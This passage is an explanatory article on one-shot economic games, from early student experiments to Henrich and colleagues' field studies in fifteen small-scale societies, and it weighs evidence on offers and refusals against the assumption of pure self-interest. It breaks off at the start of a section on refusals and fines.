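# One-shot economic games across societies and the case against pure self-interest

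## What self-interest predicts, and the games that test it

An economic game is an experiment in which people make choices about real money and each person's earnings depend on what the others choose. A player might have to divide a day's wage with a stranger or decide whether to reject a stranger's offer. In a one-shot game, partners play together only once. Researchers have run such experiments since at least the 1950s, mostly with university students, and field researchers later took them to foragers, herders and small farmers in many parts of the world.

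Researchers value these games because an old assumption in economics, that people act for their own material gain, leads to a definite prediction in each of them. Material payoff maximisation means choosing whatever yields the most money or goods for oneself, regardless of what others receive. In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) use the term "selfishness axiom" for the slightly broader assumption that people maximise their own material gains and expect others to do the same. Someone can satisfy the first part without the second. For example, a person who cares only about money may still offer half of it if he believes that his partner would reject a smaller offer.

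Selfishness is also different from rationality. As van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) point out in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, the axioms of utility theory don't require a player to care only about her own share, so a generous player can be consistent.

### The four games

The dictator game is the simplest. An experimenter allots a sum of money, the stake, to a pair of players. One player decides how much to give the other, who must accept it. A divider who maximises material payoff gives nothing, whatever they believe about the other player, because the other player has no decision to make. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) uses the game to measure altruism because kinship, hope of a return, reputation and the immediate threat of punishment cannot easily explain giving.

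The public goods game sets the individual against the group. Take four players with 10 units each. Each decides privately how many units to pay into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and shares it equally among all four, whoever paid. One unit in the fund therefore becomes two, of which every player gets 0.5. The payer has given up 1 to get 0.5 back, while the group as a whole is richer by 1. If each player pays in either everything or nothing, the earnings are these:

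| Number who pay in | Each payer ends with | Each non-payer ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | – |
| 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

Suppose two of the others pay in. The remaining player ends with 20 if he keeps his money and 15 if he pays in too. Keeping it leaves him 5 better off however many of the others pay. Paying nothing is therefore what game theorists call a dominant strategy, a choice that pays best whatever the others do. Four players who each maximise their own payoff end with 10 each, when they could have had 20. The same problem arises whenever the experimenter multiplies the fund by more than one but by less than the number of players. In the field versions covered by the 2005 article by Henrich and colleagues, the fund grew by half or doubled. Some groups instead withdrew money from an existing fund, and there the dominant strategy is to take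 as much as the rules allow.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of the stake to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if she rejects, both get nothing. The self-interested prediction comes from backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of a game back to its beginning. If the stake is 10 and offers come in whole units, a responder who wants only money accepts an offer of 1, because rejecting it would leave her with nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers 1 and keeps 9. An offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent, so either accepting or rejecting it is consistent with self-interest.

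The self-interest prediction depends on backward induction, because a weaker standard, Nash equilibrium, would allow almost any outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one per player, such that nobody can do better by changing their own plan while the others keep theirs. Suppose the stake is 10, the responder plans to refuse anything below 4, and the proposer offers 4. This is a Nash equilibrium, because he would get nothing if he offered 3 and would keep 5 instead of 6 if he offered 5, while she would lose 4 by refusing. *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Zamir, 2000) shows that every possible division of the stake, including the equal split, can be a Nash equilibrium in the same way. But the example relies on a threat that a payoff maximiser would not carry out, since refusing an offer of 3 would cost the responder 3 and gain her nothing. Backward induction removes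 the equilibria that depend on such threats, leaving only subgame perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan is the best one at every point the game might reach.

Refusals are therefore better evidence against self-interest than large offers. A self-interested proposer may make a large offer because the responder really would refuse a small one. But a self-interested responder would never refuse a positive offer in a game played once, because 3 is more than 0 whatever the responder believes about the other player. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, find equal offers less troublesome for game theory than refusals. They add that a person who pays into the fund in a public goods game might simply like to see the total grow, whereas a responder who rejects an offer destroys the whole stake.

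The third-party punishment game adds a third player with her own money to the dictator game. The divider shares a stake of 100 with a receiver who has no say, and the third player gets 50, of which she may spend 10 to take 30 away from the divider. When the divider gives 10, the divider, receiver and third player end up with 90, 10 and 50 if she does nothing, or 60, 10 and 40 if she punishes. Since punishing leaves her 10 poorer, a payoff maximiser in her place never does it, and a self-interested divider who expects this gives nothing.

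The penalty is also fairly mild. A divider who gives nothing and is certain to be punished still keeps 70. If he gives more than 30, he keeps less than 70 even when nobody punishes him. Fear of the third player therefore cannot by itself lead a payoff maximiser to give more than 30, so larger gifts need some other explanation.

### Measuring what people will accept

An ultimatum offer reflects both any goodwill the proposer has and his estimate of what the responder will accept. To separate the two, researchers compute the income-maximising offer, which earns a proposer the most on average given how often people reject each offer. In an invented example with a stake of 10, responders accept an offer of 1 in 40 per cent of cases, an offer of 3 in 80 per cent and an offer of 5 always. Offering 1 leaves the proposer with 9 if it is accepted, so it earns 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 on average. Offering 3 earns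 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, and offering 5 earns 5.0. The income-maximising offer is therefore 3, although a proposer who assumed that everybody was a payoff maximiser would offer 1.

If most proposers in this population offered 5, they would be giving up 0.6 on average. They might do so out of generosity, but they might also overestimate how often people refuse 3, or dislike risk and prefer a certain 5 to a gamble that usually pays 7 and sometimes nothing. The gap between actual and income-maximising offers is suggestive evidence about motives, but weaker than a refusal.

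Calculating the figure requires knowing how people respond to low offers, but proposers seldom make very low ones. If nobody offers a tenth of the stake, ordinary play can't show who would have refused it. The strategy method therefore has each responder answer every possible offer in advance. In the 2006 study by Henrich and colleagues, offers went up in steps of a tenth of the stake. The responder accepted or refused each one before she heard the real offer, and her answer to that offer was binding, so any refusal could cost her money. People may, however, react more calmly to a list of possible low offers than to a real one.

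Researchers use such a list to find a person's minimum acceptable offer, the lowest offer, up to half the stake, that the person accepts. Somebody who refuses zero and accepts everything from 10 to 50 per cent has a minimum acceptable offer of 10 per cent. Some experimenters save time by asking for this number directly. Güth and Kocher note that this assumes that anyone who accepts an offer would also accept any larger one. Most people do, but a few responders reject hyperfair offers, those of more than half the stake, and a single threshold would not show these rejections.

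### Why once, and why with strangers

When people deal with each other repeatedly, refusing a low offer may be an investment. A responder who turns down 1 today and gets 4 every day from tomorrow has made money by a refusal that looked spiteful. When partners meet only once, she cannot recover the loss within the game. Anonymity is meant to prevent consequences outside it, since a partner who does not know who refused him cannot reciprocate, take revenge or tell others what she did.

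There was also a more practical reason. When the German economist Werner Güth began studying bargaining in the 1970s, experimenters usually had subjects negotiate face to face and talk freely. Looks, prior acquaintance and impressions of trustworthiness could all affect the outcome, and Güth and Kocher recall that Güth wanted to remove as much of this influence as he could.

Henrich and colleagues (2010) argue in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* that cash and anonymity remove the cues that go with kinship, status or long acquaintance, so players fall back on local rules for dealing with people outside lasting relationships. If so, the games measure something narrower than general generosity, and people who share freely with their kin might give very little in them. The article also raises a common concern about interpreting the results, that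 players may not believe they are anonymous or may care what the experimenter thinks of them. In most of these experiments, the experimenter can see who chose what.

### The first ultimatum experiments and the student pattern

The first ultimatum experiment was run partly because funding was available. In September 1977, two colleagues held a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists and offered funds for experiments. Güth, newly a professor in Cologne, received 1,000 marks and ran the study with two students. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) published it as *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*.

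Falk's lecture notes, *Bargaining experiments*, give the main figures. Twenty-one pairs divided sums of between 4 and 10 marks. Proposers offered 37 per cent on average, seven of the 21 offered exactly half, and nobody offered one mark or less. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half. This looks like a step towards the self-interested prediction, but responders rejected five of the 21 offers that week. The 1982 paper, as quoted by Zamir, concluded that "subjects often rely on what they consider a fair or justified result."

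The self-interested prediction did much better in a second game from the same paper. The proposer sorted five black and nine white chips into two piles, and the responder chose a pile. Every chip was worth 2 to the proposer, while to the responder a black chip was worth 2 and a white one only 1. A self-interested proposer separates the colours. The responder then does best to take the black pile for 10, which leaves the proposer with 18. She could punish him by taking the white pile, which would give her 9 and him 10, so she would give up only 1. Van Damme and colleagues suggest that the unfairness is harder to notice here because finding it takes calculation, and that dividing and choosing is familiar from real life. How selfish people look seems to depend partly on how plainly a game shows the inequality.

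Some economists doubted that the 1982 results were evidence against game theory. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985) let a responder who rejected an offer make a counter-offer, over a sum that had shrunk from 100 pence to 25. By backward induction, she can expect about 24 pence from the second round, so she should accept 25 in the first. First-time proposers mostly offered 50, but when former responders became proposers, the most common offer fell to the predicted 25. Falk points out that the instructions had a serious flaw. They told players, partly in capital letters, that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. He also reports a reply by Güth and Tietz (1988), who changed how fast the money shrank so that backward induction gave nine tenths of it to the proposer in one version and to the responder in the other. When the predicted offer was about 10 per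 cent, average offers were 24 per cent at first and 33 per cent after the players swapped roles. When it was about 90 per cent, they were 30 and then 41 per cent. Experience moved offers towards an equal split in both versions, which in the first meant moving away from the prediction.

Hundreds of further experiments with students produced a pattern stable enough for the 2005 article by Henrich and colleagues to use as a baseline:

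| Decision | Self-interested prediction | Typical result among students |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | Nothing | Most common gift 0; average 20–30% of the stake |
| Ultimatum offer | Smallest positive amount | Most common offer 50%; average 40–45% |
| Response to an ultimatum offer of 20% | Accept | About half reject |
| One-shot payment to a public good | Nothing | Average 40–60% of what a player has, with most paying all or nothing |

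The first two rows together show that much of the proposers' apparent fairness is strategic. When the responder cannot refuse, the most common offer falls from half to nothing. In the impunity game of Bolton and Zwick (1995), the responder can refuse, but a refusal costs only her, and the proposer keeps his share. Falk reports that in the last five rounds of that game every offer matched the self-interested prediction. Dictators still give away a fifth or more of the stake on average, so fear of refusal does not explain all of the proposers' generosity. That fear is well founded, though. If half of responders reject an offer of 20 per cent, making that offer earns the proposer 40 per cent of the stake on average, less than he would keep from an equal split that nobody refuses.

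### Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo

Nearly all of this came from individual universities running their own versions of the games, so it was hard to tell whether people in different countries behaved differently or only the experiments differed. Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) ran the first careful comparison, with students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo. Falk lists what such a design has to hold constant. Experimenters may influence subjects, so the same ones should work in each place. Instructions may shift in meaning, so translators put them into the local language and back again. Players divided 1,000 tokens because a round number in dollars would be an awkward one in yen. The tokens were worth about 10 dollars, adjusted to buy roughly the same amount everywhere, and the subjects had similar backgrounds. Each player took part in ten rounds with changing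 partners, and a random draw decided which round counted for pay.

Play did not come close to the self-interested prediction in any of the four cities. The most common offer in the first round was 500 tokens in every city. By the tenth round it was still 500 in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but it had fallen to 400 in Jerusalem and to either 400 or 450 in Tokyo. Across all four cities, about 70 per cent of last-round offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the stake, and only 3 per cent were below 20 per cent.

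Responders' behavior helps to explain the differences. Students in Jerusalem accepted offers of any given size up to 600 more often than students elsewhere, and students in Tokyo accepted them more often than those in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana. This counts against the idea that students in Jerusalem were simply tougher bargainers, which would lead one to expect more rejected offers there. Low offers were most common where people were most willing to accept them, which suggests that proposers and responders in each city had roughly the same idea of what was acceptable.

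Zamir, one of the experimenters, interprets the proposers' behaviour as largely self-interested. In the American data, proposers offered 300 tokens 15 times and responders accepted four times, so the offer earned an average of 700 × 0.267, or about 187 tokens. An accepted offer of 500 left the proposer with 500. In each city, the most common offer in the last round (in Tokyo, one of the two most common) was also the one that had earned proposers the most. Zamir recalls a student in Jerusalem who complained that he had earned nothing because the other players were stupid enough to refuse money. The student, who did worse than anyone, had worked out the backward induction correctly but wrongly believed that everyone else would act on it.

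The same four groups of students also played a market version, where the self-interested prediction was correct. Nine proposers made offers to a single responder, who could accept only the best one. Anyone who offered less than nearly the whole stake could expect a rival to offer slightly more, so the equilibrium gives the responder practically everything. By the end, that was the outcome in all four cities, even among people who would have refused a fifth of the stake from a single partner. A proposer who wanted a fair division could not bring one about, because another would have outbid him. Selfish-looking behaviour in a competitive market is therefore poor evidence that the people in it are selfish.

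The ultimatum results from the four cities could mean that refusing low offers and dividing fairly evenly are part of human psychology everywhere, or that people pick up these habits in places where they handle money daily, buy from strangers, go to school for many years and rely on courts and police. Students in Tokyo and Pittsburgh share all of those conditions, so both explanations predict much the same behaviour from them. In their 2005 article, Henrich and colleagues mainly criticised the earlier research because virtually all its subjects were students, and student populations differ little compared with the full range of human societies. Students may not represent their own countries especially well either. The 2006 study by Henrich and colleagues reports that people's play in these games keeps changing through the university years and settles only in their mid-twenties.

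The differences between the cities are no easier to interpret than the similarities. Japan and Israel differ from the United States, and from each other, in religion, history, schooling and much else, and four cases are too few to test so many possible causes. Separating the two explanations requires studying people who seldom buy or sell, rarely deal with strangers and have had no contact with universities.

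## The first field experiments in fifteen small-scale societies

In the summer of 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game in Camisea, a village of about 260 people in the Peruvian Amazon. The villagers are Machiguenga, who hunt, fish and grow manioc, a starchy root, in gardens they clear from the forest. A Machiguenga family produces nearly everything it needs and seldom works with other families. The villagers almost never do business with strangers, apart from recent river trips to towns at least eight hours away.

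Machiguenga proposers in Camisea offered 26 per cent of the stake on average, as Henrich reported in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (2000). The most common offer was 15 per cent, and ten of the 21 offers were below 20 per cent. About half of student responders refuse offers that low, while the Machiguenga responders refused only one offer.

The difference from the student results could have come from the procedure, which Henrich had to adapt for people with no experience of such games. He explained the rules to the first twelve players in Spanish from a script, and a bilingual schoolteacher explained them again in Machiguenga. The other thirty heard the explanation privately, usually at home. Everyone had to answer at least two practice questions correctly before playing, and Henrich turned away several people who still could not do so after more than half an hour. The stake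 of 20 soles equaled about 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hire in the area.

To check whether the procedure had affected the results, Henrich repeated it with anthropology graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He used the same script and practice examples, with a stake of 160 dollars, again about 2.3 days' pay. The department had about 70 members, roughly the number of adults in Camisea, and in both places most players knew him and could expect to meet him again. The students offered an average of 48 per cent of the stake. None of the 15 proposers offered less than 20 per cent, and no responder refused an offer.

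Recruiting anthropology students can explain little of the 22-point gap in offers. Henrich and Smith concede in *Comparative Experimental Evidence from Machiguenga, Mapuche, Huinca, and American Populations* (2004) that these students may care more than most people about economic equality, but they also cite a 100-dollar game among employees of a Kansas City publishing company, where the average offer was 46.5 per cent.

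The comparison between responders is weaker. The UCLA students received hardly any low offers, so the only evidence of how they would have responded to one is what they told Henrich, which was that they would usually refuse less than 25 per cent. Several Machiguenga responders said that they would accept any money, however much the proposer kept, and they seemed to regard being the responder as bad luck, not as being cheated. Actual refusals show a similar difference between the Machiguenga and students elsewhere. In the first round of the Jerusalem experiment, where the average offer was a fairly low 36 per cent, students refused five of the seven offers below a fifth. The Machiguenga refused one of ten such offers.

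### From one village to fifteen societies

Many economists had come to believe that behaviour in the ultimatum game came from reasoning that all humans are born with. The Machiguenga result cast doubt on this. In *Cross-cultural Ultimatum Game Research Group*, the proposal for a larger project, Boyd and Henrich suggested training six to eight researchers who already knew very different peoples and sending them back to their field sites with a common design.

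The group grew to twelve, with ten anthropologists, one economist and one psychologist, according to *Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004). In November 1997 a MacArthur Foundation research network brought them to UCLA for three days with several behavioural economists, and together they adapted the laboratory games for remote places where many players could not read. They met again two years later to compare results.

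The researchers recruited players from 15 societies in 12 countries: three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn gardeners, four of nomadic herders and two of small farmers. Some, like the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, lived much as the Machiguenga did, so the team could see whether the Peruvian result would recur. By contrast, the Orma of Kenya often trade livestock and work for wages, and the whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia, depend on large crews of unrelated people.

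All 15 societies played the ultimatum game, with 564 pairs in total. Six groups also played a public goods game and three a dictator game. Players were anonymous to each other and played once. The ultimatum stake was at least a day's local wage everywhere, and in Lamalera it was ten days'. Samples averaged 38 pairs, compared with 29 in the four-city student experiment. The Shona of Zimbabwe had 117 pairs, but the Kazakhs and the Torguud Mongols had only ten each, so the averages for those two groups are rough.

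In most places the experimenters tested whether people understood the game and excluded those who didn't. The need for this became obvious during a pilot study in Mongolia, where some people thought that accepting an offer meant taking money from the experimenter, and others did not believe that anyone would really pay them. The researchers discarded the pilot and started again with longer instruction and repeated tests.

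### Differences in procedure

The researchers also adapted the procedure to each site, so comparisons between societies are partly comparisons of procedure. In nine societies the instructions allotted the money to the pair, and in five to the proposer. Some researchers gathered all the players in one place, while others went from house to house, sometimes over several weeks. Players in seven groups received a show-up fee.

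A few experimenters changed the procedure more than others did. Kim Hill explained the game to the Aché of Paraguay by comparing it to how they share the fat of game animals. In Ecuador, John Patton invited players to a *minga*, the local name for a cooperative work gathering. In Lamalera, Michael Alvard used packs of cigarettes because playing for cash would have looked like gambling. He also gave responders invented offers instead of the real ones to see whether they would refuse low amounts. Experimenters used some sham offers among the Aché and in Mongolia as well, but the team later gave up deception altogether.

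In their 2005 article, Henrich and colleagues argue that differences in how researchers ran the game do not explain the results. They found no reliable link across the sites between these differences and how people played. Students react little to most such changes, and raising the stake up to 25-fold moves their average offer by only 1 or 2 per cent of the stake. Some changes, such as using a quiz to choose the proposer, are known to have a larger effect, but experimenters designed those changes to have one.

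The best evidence that offers differ between groups comes from cases in which one researcher used the same procedure with different people. Henrich's average offers were 26 per cent among the Machiguenga, 34 per cent among the Mapuche, who farm in southern Chile, and 48 per cent at UCLA. Patton ran his games in Conambo, a community in Ecuador where Quichua and Achuar people live together and often intermarry. He paired players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same mixture of responders. The Quichua offered 25 per cent on average and the Achuar 43 per cent. There were only about 15 proposers in each group, but the experimenter, the place, the stake and the chance of refusal were the same for both.

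Players might also have wanted to please an anthropologist they had known for years. This would probably have made them more generous, but players in most of the societies offered less than students do. How long a researcher had spent at a site also did not predict the average offer.

Even so, the 2005 article leaves open the possibility that some of the differences between groups come from the experimenters and their methods. A change in method that has no effect on students could matter elsewhere. In their 2004 overview, Henrich and colleagues are franker about particular cases, saying they do not know whether the Lamalera whale hunters would have made such large offers with money instead of cigarettes. They also note that the Aché share meat and honey carefully but not manioc or goods bought with cash, so Hill's comparison with meat may have prompted sharing. Lamalera and the Aché had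 the two highest average offers of the project. The highest averages are therefore less certain than the lowest, where Henrich and Patton used cash and could compare groups directly.

### Offers and refusals

These are the ultimatum results for eight of the fifteen societies, from the 2005 article:

| Society | Pairs | Average offer (% of stake) | Offers refused | Refusals of offers of 20% or less |
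|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 19 | 57 | 4 of 20 (sham offers) | 3 of 8 (sham offers) |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51 | 48 | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 56 | 44 | 2 of 56 | no such offers |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 30 | 43 | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 70 | 37 | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 55 | 33 | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 21 | 26 | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
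| Quichua (Ecuador) | 15 | 25 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The Quichua offered as little as the Machiguenga, and several other groups also offered well below the 40 to 50 per cent that is usual among students. The most common offer ranged from 15 to 50 per cent across the societies, although equal splits were popular in many of them. Henrich and colleagues link part of this variation to how much a society relies on markets and on cooperation beyond the family, and they see parallels between how people played and their local customs.

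Refusals varied even more than offers. The Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers, refused almost a quarter of all offers, including nine of the 21 that were 20 per cent of the stake or less. The Tsimane refused none of their 70 offers, though nearly half were 30 per cent or less. The Gnau refused ten of 25, and both they and the neighbouring Au turned down some offers of more than half the stake as well as low ones.

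### Dictator and public goods games

In the dictator game, where the receiver cannot refuse, the Orma gave 31 per cent of the stake on average, the Tsimane 32 per cent and the Hadza 20 per cent. Student averages are similar, but the most common student gift is nothing, whereas the 2005 article reports that few or no dictators in the three societies kept everything. That claim may be too strong for the Hadza. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, a short 2001 summary by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, puts the most common Hadza gift at 10 per cent and reports that gifts of nothing and of half were also popular. Every Tsimane dictator gave something, and the most common Orma gift was half.

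Comparing each group's dictator gifts with its ultimatum offers gives a rough idea of how much of an offer was meant to avoid refusal. Tsimane proposers offered 37 per cent in the ultimatum game and gave 32 per cent in the dictator game, where the other player could not refuse. Hadza proposers offered 33 per cent and gave 20. Hadza responders often refused offers and Tsimane responders never did, so proposers in both societies behaved as if they had some idea of the risk.

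Average contributions in the six public goods games ranged from 22 to 65 per cent of the maximum possible. Machiguenga players withdrew money from a common fund, so the money they left counts as their contribution. University of Michigan students also played this version, as a control.

| Group | Players | Average payment (%) | Paid nothing (% of players) | Paid everything (% of players) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
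| Machiguenga | 21 | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| Mapuche | 12 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Michigan students | 64 | 43 | 33 | 26 |
| Tsimane | 134 | 54 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Huinca | 12 | 58 | 0 | 17 |
| Orma | 24 | 58 | 0 | 25 |
| Aché | 64 | 65 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The groups also differed in how individual contributions were spread around the average. A third of the Michigan students paid nothing and a quarter paid everything, but hardly anyone among the Aché and the Tsimane did either. In every field group except the Machiguenga, at most 5 per cent of players made the choice that would maximise their own payoff. Even among the Machiguenga, 62 per cent left something in the fund.

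Ranking the groups by their average contributions would be a mistake, because the return on contributions differed. Each unit paid into the fund returned 0.5 to the payer in the Tsimane and Orma games, 0.4 in the Mapuche, Huinca and Aché games, and 0.375 in the Machiguenga and Michigan games. Students contribute more when the return is higher, and the Machiguenga had the lowest return of any field group. It is safer to compare groups that faced the same rules and experimenters, which means comparing the Machiguenga with the Michigan students, and the Mapuche with the Huinca (the Mapuche name for their non-Mapuche Chilean neighbours). Both gaps are more than 20 points, but the samples are small. The probability that chance alone would produce such a difference is about 0.05 for the Machiguenga and Michigan and 0.09 for the Mapuche and Huinca.

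### Where self-interest fits and where it fails

The self-interested prediction was more accurate for responders than for proposers. People refused 5 per cent of ultimatum offers or fewer in about half the societies: the Aché, Tsimane, Machiguenga, Quichua, Orma, Kazakhs and the cattle herders among the Sangu of Tanzania. Student responders usually refuse more often, so by this measure people with little experience of markets came closer to economic theory than people at American universities.

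However, a low refusal rate is informative only if people received low offers. The Orma received no offers of a fifth of the stake or less, the Sangu herders and the Kazakhs received one each, and the Aché received two. The evidence that responders simply take the money comes mostly from the Machiguenga, Quichua and Tsimane, who all live in the Amazon basin and received plenty of low offers.

Accepting a low offer does not show that a person is indifferent to fairness. The Mapuche accepted ten of the twelve offers of a fifth or less, but according to Henrich and Smith they did so after long and visibly unhappy reflection. They thought the proposer should have offered more, but most were unwilling to lose the money to make the point. A payoff maximiser would also have accepted, so acceptance alone can't show whether a responder has no sense of unfairness or one too weak to make them give up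 the money.

In the remaining societies, responders clearly departed from self-interest. The Hadza, the Au, the Gnau and the Sangu farmers all rejected positive offers more often than the Pittsburgh students had.

The smallest possible offer, the standard prediction for proposers, was not common in any of the 15 societies. Even the Quichua and the Machiguenga, who offered the least, gave up about a quarter of a stake worth at least a day's pay.

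### Were high offers only prudent?

Proposers might still have been selfish if they expected refusals, in which case they should have made the offer that maximised their income. To estimate this offer for each group, the researchers fitted a curve relating the size of an offer to its chance of refusal, then found the offer with the highest average return.

The income-maximising offer could not be calculated for every group. The Aché, Tsimane, Quichua and Kazakhs rejected no offers, so there were no rejections from which to estimate it. A selfish proposer in those groups could probably have offered much less than people did. Among the Au and Gnau, it could not be calculated because larger offers were no less likely to be rejected than small ones. In seven of the remaining eight field groups, the average offer was above the income-maximising one, while among the Sangu farmers the two were about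 equal. The Achuar offered four times the income-maximising amount, according to the 2004 overview.

Refusals were so rare that these estimates could easily be wrong, so the researchers used bootstrapping to see by how much. For a group with 31 offers, a computer draws 31 offers at random from the real ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then simulates whether the responder refuses each one, using the refusal rate for offers of that size in the real game. The computer repeats this 1,000 times, calculating the average offer and the income-maximising offer each time. If the average offer is above the income-maximising offer in almost every repeat, the gap is unlikely to be an accident of who happened to play.

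| Group | Average offer (%) | Repeats with the average offer below the income-maximising offer (%) | Highest income-maximising offer in any repeat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achuar | 43 | 0.0 | 30 |
| Sangu herders | 42 | 0.0 | 33 |
| Shona | 44 | 0.0 | 40 |
| Orma | 44 | 0.0 | 40 |
| Machiguenga | 26 | 1.2 | 25 |
| Mapuche | 34 | 1.5 | 33 |
| Hadza | 33 | 25.5 | – |
| Sangu farmers | 41 | 58.9 | – |

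Simply maximising income seems a poor explanation of what proposers did in the first six groups. It remains plausible for the Hadza and the Sangu farmers, who had good reason to expect refusals. For the Pittsburgh students, whom economists often describe as income maximisers, the figure was 13.7 per cent.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Bootstrapping can only resample the responses people gave, which included one refusal among the Machiguenga, one among the Sangu herders and two each among the Achuar, Orma and Mapuche. More than a third of the resampled Machiguenga experiments would contain no refusals. If nobody refused an offer of a given size in the real game, nobody refuses it in any resample, however likely a refusal would have been in a larger group. The 2005 article acknowledges that the project needed a better way to measure what people will reject.

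Proposers may also make large offers because they dislike risk. A proposer who dislikes risk would rather keep 60 per cent of the stake for certain than have a two-thirds chance of keeping 90 per cent, although both are worth 60 per cent on average.

Economists often describe such a person with the utility function x^r, where x is the money received. If r is 1, only the average matters. If r is below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and a certain sum becomes more attractive than a gamble with the same average. The researchers worked out, for each group, the value of r that would make its average offer the best choice given the observed refusals. The Shona needed the least extreme value of the five groups whose offers called for aversion to risk. Even so, a Shona proposer with that value would be indifferent between an even chance of keeping 9 dollars out of 10 and receiving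 4 cents for certain. This fixes r:

0.5 × 9^r = 0.04^r, so 225^r = 2, and r = ln 2 / ln 225 ≈ 0.13.

The researchers took 0.81 as a more reasonable value, based on laboratory work on risky choices. A person with that value would accept about 3.80 dollars for certain in place of the same gamble, worth 4.50 dollars on average. Someone who would sell the gamble for 4 cents could hardly farm, herd or hunt, which all involve larger risks every season.

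Direct measurement also counts against risk aversion. Researchers offered Mapuche and Sangu people a series of choices between gambles for real money, and people in both societies tended to be risk-seeking. A person's attitude to risk also didn't predict their offer in the ultimatum game, though only 17 of the Mapuche players had taken both tests. The estimates of r are imprecise, because for some groups a value of 0.81 fits the data almost as well as the best one. Risk aversion may therefore have contributed a little in some places, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

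Pessimism explains the offers better. Proposers did not know the refusal rates that the researchers later calculated, so they had to guess, and people faced with unknown odds often assume the worst. The last column of the table gives the highest income-maximising offer in any of the 1,000 repeats, which is what a very pessimistic but still selfish proposer would offer. The Machiguenga and Mapuche averages are 1 point above that figure, and the Shona and Orma averages are 4 points above it. It is as if people guessed the largest offer that anyone might refuse and then went slightly higher. The 2005 article extends this account to the Achuar and the Sangu herders, but it does not fit them closely, since their averages are 13 and 9 points above the most pessimistic figure.

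Players' explanations support pessimism about refusal among the Mapuche, one of the two groups whose offers fit it best. Eleven Mapuche proposers could explain their offers, and ten of them mentioned fear of refusal. Some who offered more than half said that a spiteful person might reject even an equal split. At UCLA, 60 per cent of proposers mentioned fairness and 53 per cent mentioned fear of refusal, with some giving both reasons. The few Machiguenga who offered half did not seem to fear refusal. They called an equal split fair, and when Henrich asked whether others in the village would accept less, they said "Yes, for sure." All of them had had unusual contact with Westerners, especially missionaries, and may have learned the idea from them. The close match between the Machiguenga average and the pessimistic figure could therefore be partly a coincidence.

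In a small community, a proposer might also fear refusal because it could feel like an insult or the start of a quarrel, even when nobody knows who refused. A proposer who gives up money to avoid that is not maximising his material payoff.

Pessimism about rejection cannot explain the dictator games, because recipients cannot refuse. It might account for the 13 percentage points by which Orma ultimatum offers exceeded Orma dictator gifts, but not for the 31 per cent of the stake that Orma dictators gave. Hadza ultimatum offers were close to what a selfish and well-informed proposer would have made, yet Hadza dictators still gave away a fifth of the stake on average. Nobody ran a dictator game with the Machiguenga or the Mapuche, the two groups that pessimism fits best. But in their public goods games, where no player could refuse or punish anything, 13 of the 21 Machiguenga and all 12 Mapuche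 contributed something.

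## Paying to punish: the second round of field experiments

According to *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues 2009), critics of the first round mainly objected that players rarely refused offers and that the procedures were inconsistent. Several of the original researchers therefore returned to the field with new colleagues and ran three games using one set of procedures. They mainly wanted to measure costly punishment, which means giving up one's own money to reduce someone else's. Responders can do this in the ultimatum game, and onlookers can do it in the third-party punishment game.

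### One set of rules

The team set the stake at about a day's local wage, or around $2 in many of the poorer societies and $50 in rural Missouri. Each player also received a show-up fee of about a fifth of a day's wage before play began. The researchers invited randomly chosen adults from each community, and almost all of them came.

All the researchers used the same script. One bilingual assistant, who knew nothing about the game, translated it into the local language, and another translated it back so that the researcher could catch any change in meaning. Players heard the script as a group and then again in private, with real coins or notes laid out in front of them. To take part, a player had to say correctly what everyone would earn in two examples in a row. Players who could not do the arithmetic could move the money around and count the piles.

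In a pilot in Missouri, some responders misunderstood the strategy method, which asked them about every possible offer in advance. They thought that refusing low offers would persuade the proposer to make a better one. From then on, experimenters wrote the real offer on a slip of paper and laid it face down in front of the responder to remind them that the proposer had already decided.

The researchers also worried about collusion. In separate experiments after the first round, young activists in some villages had told everyone to offer half, and nearly everybody obeyed. According to the supplement to the 2010 article by Henrich and colleagues, the experimenters noticed because players who would normally have hesitated announced their choices at once, and they threw out the data. In the second round, the experimenters separated people who had already played from those still waiting, invited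 each day's players at short notice, and did not mention that there would be more games. They also did not deceive anyone.

Players made their dictator decisions first and their ultimatum decisions later the same day, before learning what they had received. The third-party game usually came weeks later, with mostly new players. The Tsimane sessions in Bolivia did not fully follow the protocol, because some people heard the instructions one day and played the next, and one session came straight after a church service. Henrich and colleagues argue that talking overnight or going to church would tend to make people more generous, but Tsimane offers were low.

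### Refusals and fines

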